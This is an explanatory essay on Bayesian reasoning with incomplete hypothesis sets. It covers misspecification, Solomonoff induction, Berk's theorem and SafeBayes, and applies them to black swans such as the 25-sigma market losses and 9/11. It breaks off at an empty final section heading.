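# Bounded rationality and the missing hypothesis: black swans, scientific revolutions and ambiguity aversion in reasoners who cannot consider everything

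## What does Bayesian reasoning assume, and why can no finite reasoner meet the assumption?

Bayesian reasoning, used in statistics, economics and philosophy of science, is a theory of how to hold beliefs under uncertainty and revise them when evidence arrives. It treats belief as a matter of degree. These degrees of belief, called *credences*, obey the rules of probability, so someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.6 has a credence of 0.4 in a dry day. The theory is clearest for an ideal reasoner who can consider every possibility. People, committees and computer programs can consider only a few, and the true one may not be among them. There is disagreement over how much of the criticism of Bayesian reasoning stems from this limitation.

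The reasoner begins with a list of *hypotheses*, rival accounts of how the observations come about, and takes exactly one of them to be true. Each hypothesis has a *prior*, the credence it gets before the evidence, and a *likelihood*, the probability that the evidence would have if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and divides by the total over the whole list. The result is the *posterior*, the credence after the evidence:

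P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / [sum over every h′ on the list of P(e | h′) × P(h′)]

Suppose someone finds a coin in a conjuror's drawer and considers two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it is weighted to land heads 80% of the time. She gives them priors of 0.9 and 0.1. She tosses the coin five times and gets five heads. A fair coin does that with probability 0.031, and the weighted one with probability 0.328. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.028 and 0.033, and dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of 0.46 for the fair coin and 0.54 for the weighted one.

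Suppose the coin actually has two heads, a possibility she left off her list. After twenty heads in a row, her credence in the weighted coin is above 0.999, but she still puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 0.80, and no further run of heads will raise it above that. If she had given the two-headed coin a prior of one in a thousand, scaling the others down to make room, its posterior after the same twenty tosses would be 0.46 and would rise with each further head. Leaving it off the list amounts to giving it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior.

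A reasoner can also assign a hypothesis zero probability without noticing. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes a reasoner who wants to confirm that all ravens are black and spreads her prior smoothly over every possible proportion of black ravens. Any single proportion then has probability zero, including exactly one, so the general law stays at zero however many black ravens she sees. Her forecasts are barely affected, though. If the prior is uniform, after 98 black ravens she expects the next to be black with probability 0.99. This is because proportions close to one give nearly the same forecasts as the law, whereas the list in the coin example had no hypothesis close to the two-headed coin.

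### Realizability

A reasoner's *hypothesis set* is the collection of hypotheses to which it gives some probability at a given time. The *true hypothesis* is the one that gives the actual probabilities of what will be observed. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the set. *Embedded Agency* (2019) states it as the requirement that the prior give at least some probability to the environment producing the observations. Statisticians call a failure of realizability *misspecification*.

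Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by pointing out that the influence of the prior fades as evidence accumulates. Fuchs and Hartmann (2024), in *Novel Predictions for Boundedly Rational Agents*, note that the agent in this answer converges on the truth because the truth was among the alternatives from the start. Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, proves that if one model in the set is correct and has a prior above zero, the reasoner's forecasts will, with probability one, converge to that model's. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, places similar conditions on convergence (a finite set of states, each with positive probability) and doubts that it makes sense to speak of a true distribution in a large enough problem.

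One guarantee holds even without realizability. A Bayesian who gives hypothesis h a prior of π(h) assigns any sequence of evidence at least π(h) times the probability that h assigns it. On a logarithmic scale, she can therefore never fall behind h by more than log(1/π(h)). For a prior of one in a thousand, the limit is about ten bits in total, however long the sequence runs, where losing one bit means having assigned half as much probability to what happened. The argument works for every hypothesis in her set, true or false, so it limits how far she can fall behind the best forecaster in the set, but it doesn't guarantee that this forecaster is any good.

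### Solomonoff's complete list

The obvious solution is to include every hypothesis. Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed a way to do this in 1964. In *Solomonoff induction*, the hypotheses are computer programs that generate sequences of observations. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −n, so each extra bit halves the prior. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes the resulting set as all computable probability measures. It argues that the set covers essentially any conceivable natural environment, because any precise description of a process can be turned into a program. If the world follows computable rules, realizability holds. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method's total prediction error over an infinite future is then finite, whatever computable process generates the data.

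Nobody can run this method, because weighing the programs requires knowing which of them reproduce the observations so far. Some programs run for a long time and then print the right sequence, others run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can tell the two kinds apart. The best a computer can do is run more and more programs for longer and longer. The weights then rise slowly towards their correct values, but the computer can never calculate how far off they still are.

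A cleverer algorithm would not help either. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports a later result of Solomonoff's, that any predictor with his error bound must be incomputable. Given any predictor that a computer can run, a second program can run it, check which of 0 and 1 it rates more likely to come next, and output the other. The predictor never gives the actual next digit a probability above one half, so it loses at least one bit at every step, forever. Yet the sequence is computable, and the short program that produced it would have forecast every digit. Every computable reasoner therefore fails to learn at least one computable world.

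Solomonoff himself, in *Algorithmic Probability*, held that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", and for many purposes he may be right, since a rough approximation can forecast well. But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points to the price: the computable approximations do not converge on the truth in every computable world, and that universal convergence was the reason for wanting the method in the first place. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, sets the proposal against a more general view of priors, on which a prior expresses assumptions about how the world goes that have no absolute justification. If so, no prior is universal. (Solomonoff's weights also depend on the programming language in which one measures length.)

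Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to choose actions as well as to forecast, can lack the true hypothesis. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is incomputable, while its hypotheses are all computable or nearly so. When two such agents share a world, each faces an environment that its own hypothesis set does not contain. The bound on forecasting losses still holds there, but according to *Embedded Agency* the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well need realizability as an extra assumption. The same work objects that AIXI has to be much bigger than the world it learns about, whereas a real reasoner is a small part of its world.

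Considering even a decent fraction of the possibilities is impractical, because their number grows so quickly. There are 2 to the power n strings of n bits, and so up to that many programs of that length. That is about a thousand at ten bits and about 1.3 × 10^30 at a hundred bits, which is roughly a dozen typed characters. A machine that tested a billion billion programs a second would need some 40,000 years to test all the hundred-bit ones. The number of possible causal diagrams, in which arrows between variables show what influences what and no chain of arrows leads back to its start, grows even faster. OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes* lists 25 for three variables, 29,281 for five and about 4.2 × 10^18 for ten. These counts don't include the different strengths each arrow could have.

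A finite reasoner can sometimes handle infinitely many hypotheses. The raven-watcher handled infinitely many proportions with one line of algebra, because the hypotheses differed only in the value of a single number. Laskey's result likewise allows each model in the set to contain infinitely many parameter values. But when hypotheses differ in structure, no formula sums over all of them, and the reasoner has to consider them more or less one at a time.

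### Small worlds and bounded rationality

The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave Bayesian decision theory its standard axioms in 1954, knew that he was describing someone who could not exist. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) defines the world as whatever a person is uncertain about, and a state as a description of it that omits nothing relevant. A dozen eggs, each good or rotten, make a world of 4,096 states. In the limiting case, the *grand world*, a person chooses once, now, how to live the rest of his life in light of everything that might happen. Savage called this demand "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot even plan a picnic that way. Instead, they carve out a *small world* and reason carefully inside it. Someone who cares only about the one brown egg in the dozen needs only two states, each combining 2,048 of the originals. Savage had no general rule for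 choosing small worlds and left the choice to judgment and experience. He also saw that a small world may satisfy every axiom and still yield probabilities that conflict with those of the grand world, so coherence within a small world does not guarantee accuracy. Binmore reads him as restricting the whole theory to small worlds. The text is a little milder than that, since Savage ridicules only one principle carried to its extreme and goes on to defend that principle as the right thing to study.

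Herbert Simon started from the limits of real decision-makers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces the term to a work of his from 1957, and the programme to 1955, when he asked economists to replace the all-knowing "economic man" with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have. Simon's agent looks at a few options and takes the first that is good enough, which he called satisficing. This can be sensible for any physical being, because thinking takes time and energy, and delay can do harm. Fuchs and Hartmann extend the idea from options to hypotheses. Someone looking for a flat can stop at one that is good enough, but an investigator who stops at a suspect who fits the evidence well may have the wrong man, because someone else might fit it just as well. A *bounded reasoner* has limited time, memory and computing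 power, and no general assurance that the true hypothesis is in the set it considers.

### Three ways a hypothesis can be absent

Savage insisted that a small world ignores distinctions between states but does not leave states out, except perhaps those the person regards as virtually impossible. The brown egg is either good or rotten, so the two coarse states cover every case. Leaving out the two-headed coin is a different kind of simplification because it omits a possibility, and it can happen in three ways.

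The reasoner may be unable to *state* the hypothesis. If her language, concepts or mathematics cannot express it, she cannot find it by searching within them. AIXI, for example, cannot express the hypothesis that its world contains its twin. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives a purer example. Suppose Solomonoff's method is rebuilt on a richer logic, and an alien claims to own a device that decides whether any sentence in that logic is true. A theorem by Alfred Tarski shows that the logic cannot define its own truth, so the method gives the alien's claim probability zero, whereas a person would give it some small chance.

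Or she could state the hypothesis but has not *thought of* it, as when she overlooks a suspect who lives in the next street. This case has the largest literature, which is scattered under many headings. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) collect "unforeseen contingencies" and "unawareness" from economics, "state space uncertainty" from philosophy and "bolts from the blue" from the study of organisations, among others.

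The last way, which is easier to miss, is that she has the hypothesis but has not *worked out what it predicts*. Savage remarked that his ideal person cannot be uncertain about any decidable mathematical proposition, and so could name the ten-thousandth digit of π, which anyone else would have to calculate. A chess player can know all the rules and still not know whether White can force a win. Similarly, she has a prior for the hypothesis but no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule, and until she works one out, she cannot count the evidence for or against the hypothesis.

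General relativity went through all three conditions. A physicist in 1800 could not have written the theory down, because the geometry of curved space did not yet exist. By 1900 the mathematics existed, but nobody had thought of the theory. Albert Einstein had the equations in November 1915, but physicists took decades to work out that they imply black holes. The remedy for the first condition is new concepts, for the second it is search, and for the third it is computation.

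### The claim under examination

Four writers who doubted that probability covers all uncertainty described the phenomena discussed here. The economist Frank Knight distinguished *risk*, which can be given a probability, from *uncertainty*, which cannot. As Jaffe (2017) summarises him in *Knightian Uncertainty*, uncertainty includes both events too little known to be given a probability and events whose possibility nobody had considered. Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in 1962 that a science works for long stretches within one shared framework, or *paradigm*, and then replaces it in a revolution. In 2007 Nassim Taleb, a former trader, used the term *black swan* for a high-impact event that nobody foresaw but that looks explicable afterwards. Daniel Ellsberg, then a decision theorist, predicted in 1961 that people offered an urn with 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white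 in unknown proportion would rather bet on red than on black, a preference now called *ambiguity aversion*.

The claim is that black swans, scientific revolutions and ambiguity aversion can all be explained as approximate Bayesian reasoning with an incomplete set of hypotheses. On this account, black swans are events that follow from hypotheses nobody held, revolutions happen when a search finally reaches a better hypothesis, and Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty is just the limited knowledge of a bounded reasoner. The account fits ambiguity aversion less well. Ellsberg's urn has only 21 possible compositions, which are easy to list, so people cannot be avoiding it because of a composition no one has thought of. If limited reasoning explains this aversion at all, it must be because people haven't worked out the consequences of the compositions, or because they have suspicions about the experimenter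 that the description of the urn leaves out.

Laskey and Binmore agree that a bounded reasoner's hypothesis set is incomplete, but they disagree about whether there is a complete set, however far out of reach, that her reasoning should approximate. Laskey treats the reasoner's search through small models as an approximation to a larger model that the reasoner would prefer if she could compute it, but does not assume that the reasoner has any beliefs about the grand world. Binmore argues that once an event has occurred that the reasoner never considered, nothing in Savage's theory obliges her to keep following Bayes' rule, and she may reasonably change her mind in ways the rule forbids.

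## What happens to beliefs when the true hypothesis is missing?

When the true hypothesis is missing, Bayes' rule still produces posteriors that add up to one. Usually one hypothesis ends up with nearly all the credence, even though every hypothesis in the set is false. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk worked out which one it will be. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits him as the first to study how the posterior behaves under misspecification as data accumulate.

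### Berk's theorem

Berk's answer depends on how badly each hypothesis forecasts, as measured by its *KL divergence* from the truth (the letters stand for Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler). If the true hypothesis gives outcome x a probability of p(x), and another hypothesis gives it q(x), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = [sum over every outcome x of p(x) × log(p(x) / q(x))]

The logarithm is how much log-probability q loses, compared with the true hypothesis, when x happens. Multiplying it by p(x) and summing over all outcomes gives the average loss per observation. The divergence is zero if the two hypotheses give every outcome the same probability and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

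Berk's theorem is that, under some technical conditions, the posterior gathers on the hypotheses in the set with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) sketches the reason. Take two hypotheses, h and k. Each observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of their likelihoods, and so adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. Over many independent observations, the average of these additions approaches its expected value, which is the difference between the two divergences. After n observations, therefore,

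log-odds of h over k ≈ log of the prior odds + n × [D(p‖k) − D(p‖h)]

The prior odds are fixed, while the other term grows with n, so the odds in favour of the closer hypothesis grow exponentially. This holds even if neither hypothesis is true. If one is true, its divergence is zero, and the argument becomes the familiar one that a Bayesian converges on the truth.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it does so 70% of the time. The divergences are

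- for 0.4: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) = 0.020 nats per toss
- for 0.7: 0.5 × log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.3) = 0.087 nats per toss

The difference is 0.067 nats per toss, or about 6.7 nats over 100 tosses. If she started with even odds, her expected log-odds after 100 tosses correspond to odds of about 800 to 1 for 0.4. Chance can still leave 0.7 ahead at this point, because a fair coin gives 56 or more heads in 100 tosses about 14% of the time. After 1,000 tosses, 0.7 is ahead less than one time in a thousand.

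Learning has made her forecasts worse. When her credence was evenly split, she put the chance of heads at 0.55, the average of the two hypotheses. Now that she is nearly certain of 0.4, she puts it at 0.40, which is twice as far from the truth. Bayes' rule moves credence towards the best single hypothesis, but here a mixture of the two was more accurate than either.

### When two false hypotheses fit equally well

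Now suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 0.25 and 0.75. Both have a divergence of 0.144 nats, so neither has an advantage under Berk's theorem. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. If she starts with even odds, her odds after any number of flips are 3^(heads − tails).

With 55 heads in 100 tosses, heads lead by ten, and the odds for 0.75 are 3^10, or 59,049 to 1. A fair coin gives a lead of ten or more, in either direction, in about 37% of runs of 100 tosses. Longer runs tend to make the odds more extreme, because the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, about a third of runs have a lead of 100 or more, which means odds of at least 5 × 10^47 to 1. The lead keeps returning to zero and changing sides, so if she keeps tossing, she will alternate forever between being almost certain of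 one hypothesis and almost certain of the other. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, attribute this observation to Berk as well.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyse the same problem with two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.2 or 0.8. They report that Yang, who called it the "fair balance paradox" in 2007, suspected that it causes the overconfident results biologists get when they reconstruct evolutionary trees with Bayesian methods. They also show that learning is slower when the true hypothesis is missing, even if one of the available hypotheses is better than the other. If the true chance of heads is 0.6, the better hypothesis is 0.8, but after 50 tosses 0.2 is still level or ahead in about one run in ten. If the true chance were 0.8, this would happen in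 fewer than one run in ten thousand.

Odds of 59,049 to 1 mean only that one hypothesis gave the tosses 59,049 times the probability that the other did. Both may still fit the tosses badly. The fair-coin hypothesis, which was not in the set, gives the same sequence about 7,300 times the probability that 0.75 does. Dividing by the total over the listed hypotheses hides this poor fit, but checking each hypothesis directly against the tosses would reveal it. A posterior close to one therefore measures how the listed hypotheses compare with each other and does not measure whether any of them is good.

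A different kind of tie arises when several hypotheses make exactly the same forecasts, so no evidence can separate them. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, shows that the posterior may still favor one of them. In his example, a worker wants to explain her stalled career. She may have no ability, in which case her circumstances don't matter, or she may have some ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. Both explanations fit perfectly, but the first needs only one quantity to take a special value, while the second needs two. Many more of the possibilities close to the first therefore fit almost as well. She ends up concluding that she has no ability, whatever her prior, provided that it is smooth and rules nothing out. Jin's result also covers cases in which every hypothesis is false, and he finds that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which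 explanation the posterior favors.

If the reasoner acts as well as watches, her actions can change the data, and so change which false hypothesis is closest to the truth. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) explains that Berk's conclusion still holds if her behaviour settles down, but her behaviour may never settle. Jin cites a 1991 result of Nyarko's in which the data from each action support a hypothesis under which a different action is best, so the reasoner cycles between actions forever.

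### Why Doob's theorem gives no protection

In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that, if the data are informative enough to tell the hypotheses apart, a Bayesian's posterior will concentrate on the true one with probability one. That probability comes from her own prior, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that she will find the truth if her prior leaves out the true hypothesis.

The reasoner who thinks that the coin's chance of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75 is certain, before the first toss, that the long-run proportion of heads will approach one of these two numbers. If it does, her posterior will settle on the right hypothesis, in line with Doob's theorem. If the coin is fair, the proportion approaches 0.5 and her posterior never settles, but she gives the set of all such sequences a probability of zero and so sees no reason to worry about them.

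Laskey's convergence result has the same limitation, since it describes what an agent who thinks one of her models is correct should expect of her own forecasts. These theorems show that Bayesian reasoning is self-consistent, in that nobody who follows it expects to be misled forever. But someone with a hopeless list of hypotheses can be just as sure of this as someone with a good one.

### An experiment with regression

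The coin examples use only two hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) tested whether a richer set would avoid the problem, using *linear regression*, a widely used statistical method that predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of other variables plus random noise. Their Bayesian reasoner considered models with 0 to 50 variables, all of which assumed that the amount of noise is the same everywhere.

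Only this assumption was wrong. In a random half of the simulated observations, every variable and the quantity to predict were exactly zero. In the other half, the quantity was 0.1 times the sum of the first four variables, plus noise. The best model in the set used those four variables with exactly the right weights, so it gave the best possible predictions. The observations at zero look harmless because they lie exactly where that model predicts.

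They led the reasoner to put most of her credence on models with far too many variables and to be overconfident about how accurate her predictions would be. According to the 2014 version, her average squared error was about three times that of the best model until she had seen about 100 observations. She eventually recovered, but this took much longer when the experimenters allowed up to 100 variables. When they made the noise the same everywhere, as the models assumed, she did very well, and the extra variables did no harm.

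This happens because the reasoner forecasts with a mixture of hypotheses, and a mixture can be closer to the truth than any of its members. For example, an even mixture of hypotheses that give heads a probability of 0.25 and 0.75 forecasts a fair coin perfectly. In the experiment, the reasoner's forecasts were very confident for the observations at zero. The log-probability gained there outweighed the losses elsewhere, so credence stayed on complicated models that predicted badly. After about 90 observations, the mixture was more than 30 nats ahead of the best single model. Under the reasoner's own prior, the probability of such a lead was less than one in ten trillion.

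This doesn't violate the guarantee that a Bayesian never falls far behind the best forecaster in her set, because that guarantee concerns log-probability, and on that measure she was ahead. But her predictions would have disappointed someone who wanted them to be close to the right number, which is what most people use regression for.

With 50 or 100 variables, the reasoner eventually reached the best model, as Berk's theorem would suggest, but far too slowly to be of use. The trend in the results suggests that she might never reach it if the number of variables were unlimited. Grünwald and van Ommen stress that they haven't proved this, although Grünwald and Langford proved in 2007 that it can happen in a more artificial problem. Theorems that do guarantee convergence for very large hypothesis sets, such as those in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) and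 *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013), require considerably stronger conditions than are needed when the truth is in the set.

### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the evidence less weight. They raise each likelihood to a power η, the *learning rate*, before multiplying it by the prior:

new posterior ∝ likelihood^η × prior

This is Bayes' rule when η = 1, and the reasoner learns nothing when η = 0. In the example with 55 heads, a learning rate of 0.5 would reduce the odds from 59,049:1 to 243:1, and a rate of 0.1 would reduce them to 3:1.

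The learning rate η is hard to choose. Treating it as one more unknown and learning it by Bayes' rule fails, because the mixture of hypotheses has a good log-probability, which makes a rate close to one look best. A method called SafeBayes instead tries a range of rates. For each rate, it goes through the data in order and scores how well hypotheses drawn at random from the posterior would have predicted the next observation. Because this test scores hypotheses individually, bad ones score poorly even if their mixture predicts well. In a simpler version of the experiment, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4.

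With the wrong models, SafeBayes did far better than ordinary Bayesian regression, and with the right ones it did only slightly worse. It should also help for a mathematical reason. If η is small enough, the slowed-down posterior is identical to the ordinary posterior for a different hypothesis set that does contain the truth. The reasoner could not write that set down without knowing the truth, but the unknown part cancels out of the calculation. However, she learns more slowly by a constant factor.

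It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The paper describes its data as chosen "evilly", though it cites later work by De Heide in which SafeBayes substantially outperformed ordinary Bayesian methods on several real data sets. According to the supplementary material, SafeBayes cannot handle some problems with misspecification. Lowering the learning rate doesn't add the fair coin to a set that lacks it. Other statisticians have proposed different ways to choose η, some based on resampling the data, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that these differ significantly in both motivation and implementation.

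### When is a wrong model good enough?

Gelman and Shalizi think that every model in social science is false, but that many are still useful. On their view, reasoning based on a model is reliable as long as the model resembles the source of the data closely enough in the respects that matter for its purpose.

The reasoner who has settled on 0.4 for a fair coin loses 0.020 nats per toss, which means she gives the actual outcomes about 2% less probability, on average, than she should. For many purposes that is fine. If someone offers her £3 for each head in return for a £1 stake, she values the bet at £1.20 when it is worth £1.50, and she rightly accepts. But if the payout is £2.20, she values the bet at 88p when it is worth £1.10, and she will turn down a profitable bet every time. A false probability does no harm to a choice if it falls on the same side of the break-even point as the true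 one.

The hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence can also be a poor choice for the reasoner's task. Suppose a coin lands heads 99% of the time, and the reasoner considers only a fair coin and a two-headed one. The first tail eliminates the two-headed coin, which gave tails a probability of zero, and from then on she puts the chance of heads at 0.5. If her task is only to guess each toss, she would do much better with the two-headed hypothesis, which is right 99% of the time. The problem arises because KL divergence penalises confident mistakes without limit, while some tasks do not. In linear regression, however, the hypothesis with the smallest divergence also has the smallest squared error of any in the set, so the only concern is whether the reasoner will find it.

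Whether a model very close to the truth is safe to use depends on how closeness is measured. *When Bayesian Inference Shatters* (Owhadi and Scovel, 2013) shows that, by some standard measures of distance, any Bayesian model has another one arbitrarily close to it that leads to the opposite conclusion, however much data there is. For example, suppose someone is almost certain that a coin is fair, and tosses it 100 times. Now move one billionth of her prior to the hypothesis that the coin had to produce exactly the sequence she saw, and will land tails from now on. The fair coin gave that sequence a probability of about 8 × 10^−31, so the odds for the strange hypothesis are now more than 10^21 to 1. This is less alarming in practice, because nobody could add the right sequence to her prior before seeing it. But a nearly correct prior still guarantees nothing without some argument about which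 errors are likely.

Small errors also grow when a decision depends on a long run of events. The reasoner who believes the chance of heads is 0.4 is only slightly wrong about the next toss, but she puts the chance of ten heads in a row at about 1 in 9,500, when it is really 1 in 1,024. So a model that forecasts ordinary events fairly well can be wrong by a factor of nine about a rare one, and she has little reason to suspect the error if she sees only ordinary events.

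## Are black swans events that nobody had a hypothesis for?

Faulkner and colleagues quote Nassim Taleb's three-part definition of a black swan from his 2007 book. The event lies outside what people normally expect, because nothing in the past convincingly pointed to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. Afterwards, people make up explanations that make it seem predictable. Surprises with different causes fit this definition, and a missing hypothesis explains only some of them.

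Some surprises are *rare events under a sound model*. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of 1 in 2.5 million has no reason to revise her view of how lotteries work, because people win about as often as she expected. Taleb calls some high-impact events *grey swans*, which *Quantifying the Unexpected* (2022) describes as unpredictable but not unexpected.

Other surprises are *underrated events*. The reasoner's model includes the event but gives it far too low a probability, and she lacks a hypothesis that would make it reasonably likely. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that those who blame black swans on a changing environment overlook this case, because people can misjudge how likely an event is and how much it matters even in a world that never changes.

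Finally, there are *unrepresented events*, which the reasoner does not consider at all. Feduzi and Runde, in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*, describe a gambler who has never heard of seven-sided dice and sees one land on 7. They reserve the term "black swan" for this kind of surprise. On their definition, a black swan need not be rare, since a fair seven-sided die lands on 7 one time in seven. An event is also a black swan only for the people who didn't imagine it.

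Faulkner and colleagues also distinguish possibilities that a person never imagined from those she imagined and wrongly dismissed. A roulette player may know that American wheels have a 00 but believe she is playing on a European one, which doesn't. Under Bayes' rule she is no different from a player who has never heard of a 00, because both give it a probability of zero. But she needs better evidence about the wheel, while the other player first has to think of the 00. The original black swan was a possibility that people had imagined and dismissed. The Roman poet Juvenal used the phrase for something so rare that it hardly exists, about sixteen centuries before Dutch sailors found black swans in Australia.

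### Moves of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained why one of the bank's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value so far that year. He said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The standard deviation, or sigma, measures the typical size of a daily move. Under a *normal distribution*, or bell curve, moves many times that size almost never happen.

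Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that, under a normal distribution, a 25-sigma event should happen once in 1.3 × 10^135 years, whereas commentators at the time said once in 100,000 years. A loss of at least two sigma should happen on about one trading day in 44, and a loss of at least five sigma on one day in about 14,000 years. A 25-sigma loss on any given day is about as likely as winning the lottery described above 21 or 22 times in a row.

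A *fat-tailed* distribution gives large moves much more probability than a normal distribution does. Its *tail exponent* measures how quickly the probability falls as the moves get larger. With an exponent of 3, doubling the size of a large loss divides its probability by about eight. A fat-tailed distribution can move the decimal point in the probability by more than 130 places, which is enough to make a practical difference. Dowd and colleagues reject this defence because they think a shift of a hundred places would not matter in practice. The table uses Student's t, a standard family of fat-tailed distributions, and 250 trading days a year.

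| Distribution of daily moves | Chance of a 25-sigma loss on a given day | Expected once in |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 × 10^−138 | 1.3 × 10^135 years |
| Student's t, tail exponent 3 | 1 in 74,000 | 300 years |
| Student's t, tail exponent 2 | 1 in 1,250 | 5 years |

(The last distribution has no finite standard deviation, so the comparison matches its scale to that of the normal distribution instead.)

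Fat tails alone cannot explain "several days in a row". If each day is independent of the last, even with an exponent of 3, three such losses in a row should happen about once in 1.6 trillion years. But turbulent days in markets tend to cluster. If the typical daily move grows tenfold during a crisis, a loss of 25 of the old standard deviations is only 2.5 of the new ones, which has a chance of about 1 in 160 each day even under a normal distribution. So the bank's model may have lacked the hypothesis that a calm period could give way to a turbulent one.

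Someone with very little prior credence in a better hypothesis would still have come to favour it after an extreme event. Taleb shows this in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called the loss a ten-sigma event. The probability of such a loss is about 8 × 10^−24 under a normal distribution, but 1 in 203 under a Student's t with an exponent of 2. Someone who had put only one chance in ten billion on the fat-tailed distribution should therefore have favoured it by about 65 billion to one after the loss.

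These odds compare only two hypotheses. *Heavy Tailed Distributions in Finance* (2015) points out that a distribution with a single peak and a finite standard deviation can still give a probability of up to 1 in 225 to a move of ten sigma or more, up or down. So the loss is overwhelming evidence against the normal distribution, but it doesn't establish which alternative is right.

The banks' mistake is hard to blame on the limits of human thought. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot had proposed fat-tailed distributions for cotton prices in 1963, and a bank could easily have used one. Dowd and colleagues suggest that the banks were incredibly unlucky, incompetent, or both. They also quote a commentator who noted that Citigroup, another bank with large losses, had paid out billions in fees and bonuses while it accumulated bad mortgage debt. People who profit from a model have a reason not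 to look for a better one, which a theory of bounded reasoning leaves out.

### Events that were not on the list

Feduzi and Runde report that the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which guards the airspace of the United States and Canada, had considered the possibility of hijackers using airliners as missiles two years before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and had even simulated an attack on the World Trade Center. The hypothesis therefore existed. The attacks still look like a clear case of an unrepresented event because most people, including most of those who might have acted on the hypothesis, had never imagined it.

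COVID-19 is a weaker case. Many governments and financial institutions called the pandemic a black swan, but *Quantifying the Unexpected* notes that several studies and Taleb himself had warned that a new virus might spread. The paper also proposes a statistical test for black swans. Based on the number of casualties, the test classes the First World War and the 2001 attacks as black swans. It classes the stock market crash of October 1987 as only a grey swan. Such a test can show that an event was extreme compared with earlier ones, but not whether anyone had thought of it.

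The side effects of the insecticide DDT come closer to an event that nobody had a hypothesis for. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), people were using DDT widely and without control before scientists had considered the side effects that later gave it a bad name. It would be very hard to prove that no one had thought of them, but a regulator who had asked the experts for a list of risks would not have found them on it.

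Some events may be impossible to foresee even in principle. Feduzi and Runde distinguish unimagined events that arise because the world produces something truly new from those that a person with unlimited ability to gather and process evidence could have anticipated. The economist G. L. S. Shackle emphasised such novelty. He held that economic decisions change the conditions under which people make them, so nobody can list all the possible consequences beforehand (Svetlova and van Elst, 2012, *How Is Non-Knowledge Represented in Economic Theory?*). If he was right, considering more hypotheses would not prevent every surprise. But Feduzi and Runde add that people may imagine something new that they could not infer from the evidence, as futurists sometimes do. So novelty makes an event harder to predict, but not impossible to list.

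### Why they look obvious afterwards

Checking a hypothesis is often much easier than finding it. Few people can see at a glance which two numbers multiply to give 8,633, but anyone who hears "89 and 97" can confirm the answer in a minute. The reasoner with the conjuror's coin could see twenty heads in a row without thinking of a two-headed coin. Once someone suggests one, the tosses she has already seen make it a serious possibility. Because she already had the evidence, it then seems to her that she should have known.

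The DC-10 airliner failed in this way on several early flights. Slovic and colleagues explain that its designers had not realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. The designers presumably knew where the compartment was and where the controls ran, and the danger is plain once someone has connected these facts.

The bounded-reasoning account conflicts with part of Taleb's definition. Taleb says that nothing in the past convincingly pointed to the event and that people make up explanations afterwards. On the bounded-reasoning account, the evidence did point to the event, but people only thought of the explanation afterwards. Each view seems right about some cases. A later explanation can feel convincing even if the earlier evidence was weak. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode ended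 gave that ending a higher probability than people who didn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew.

Telling the two apart requires asking how probable the evidence made the event before it happened. Suppose a security agency's files are consistent with 1,000 different plots, all equally likely, and exactly one of them is real. After the attack, investigators can find every clue to it in the files. But before the attack, even an analyst whose hypotheses included every plot would have given this one a probability of only 1 in 1,000, so the attack would still have surprised her.

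### Allowing for events one cannot imagine

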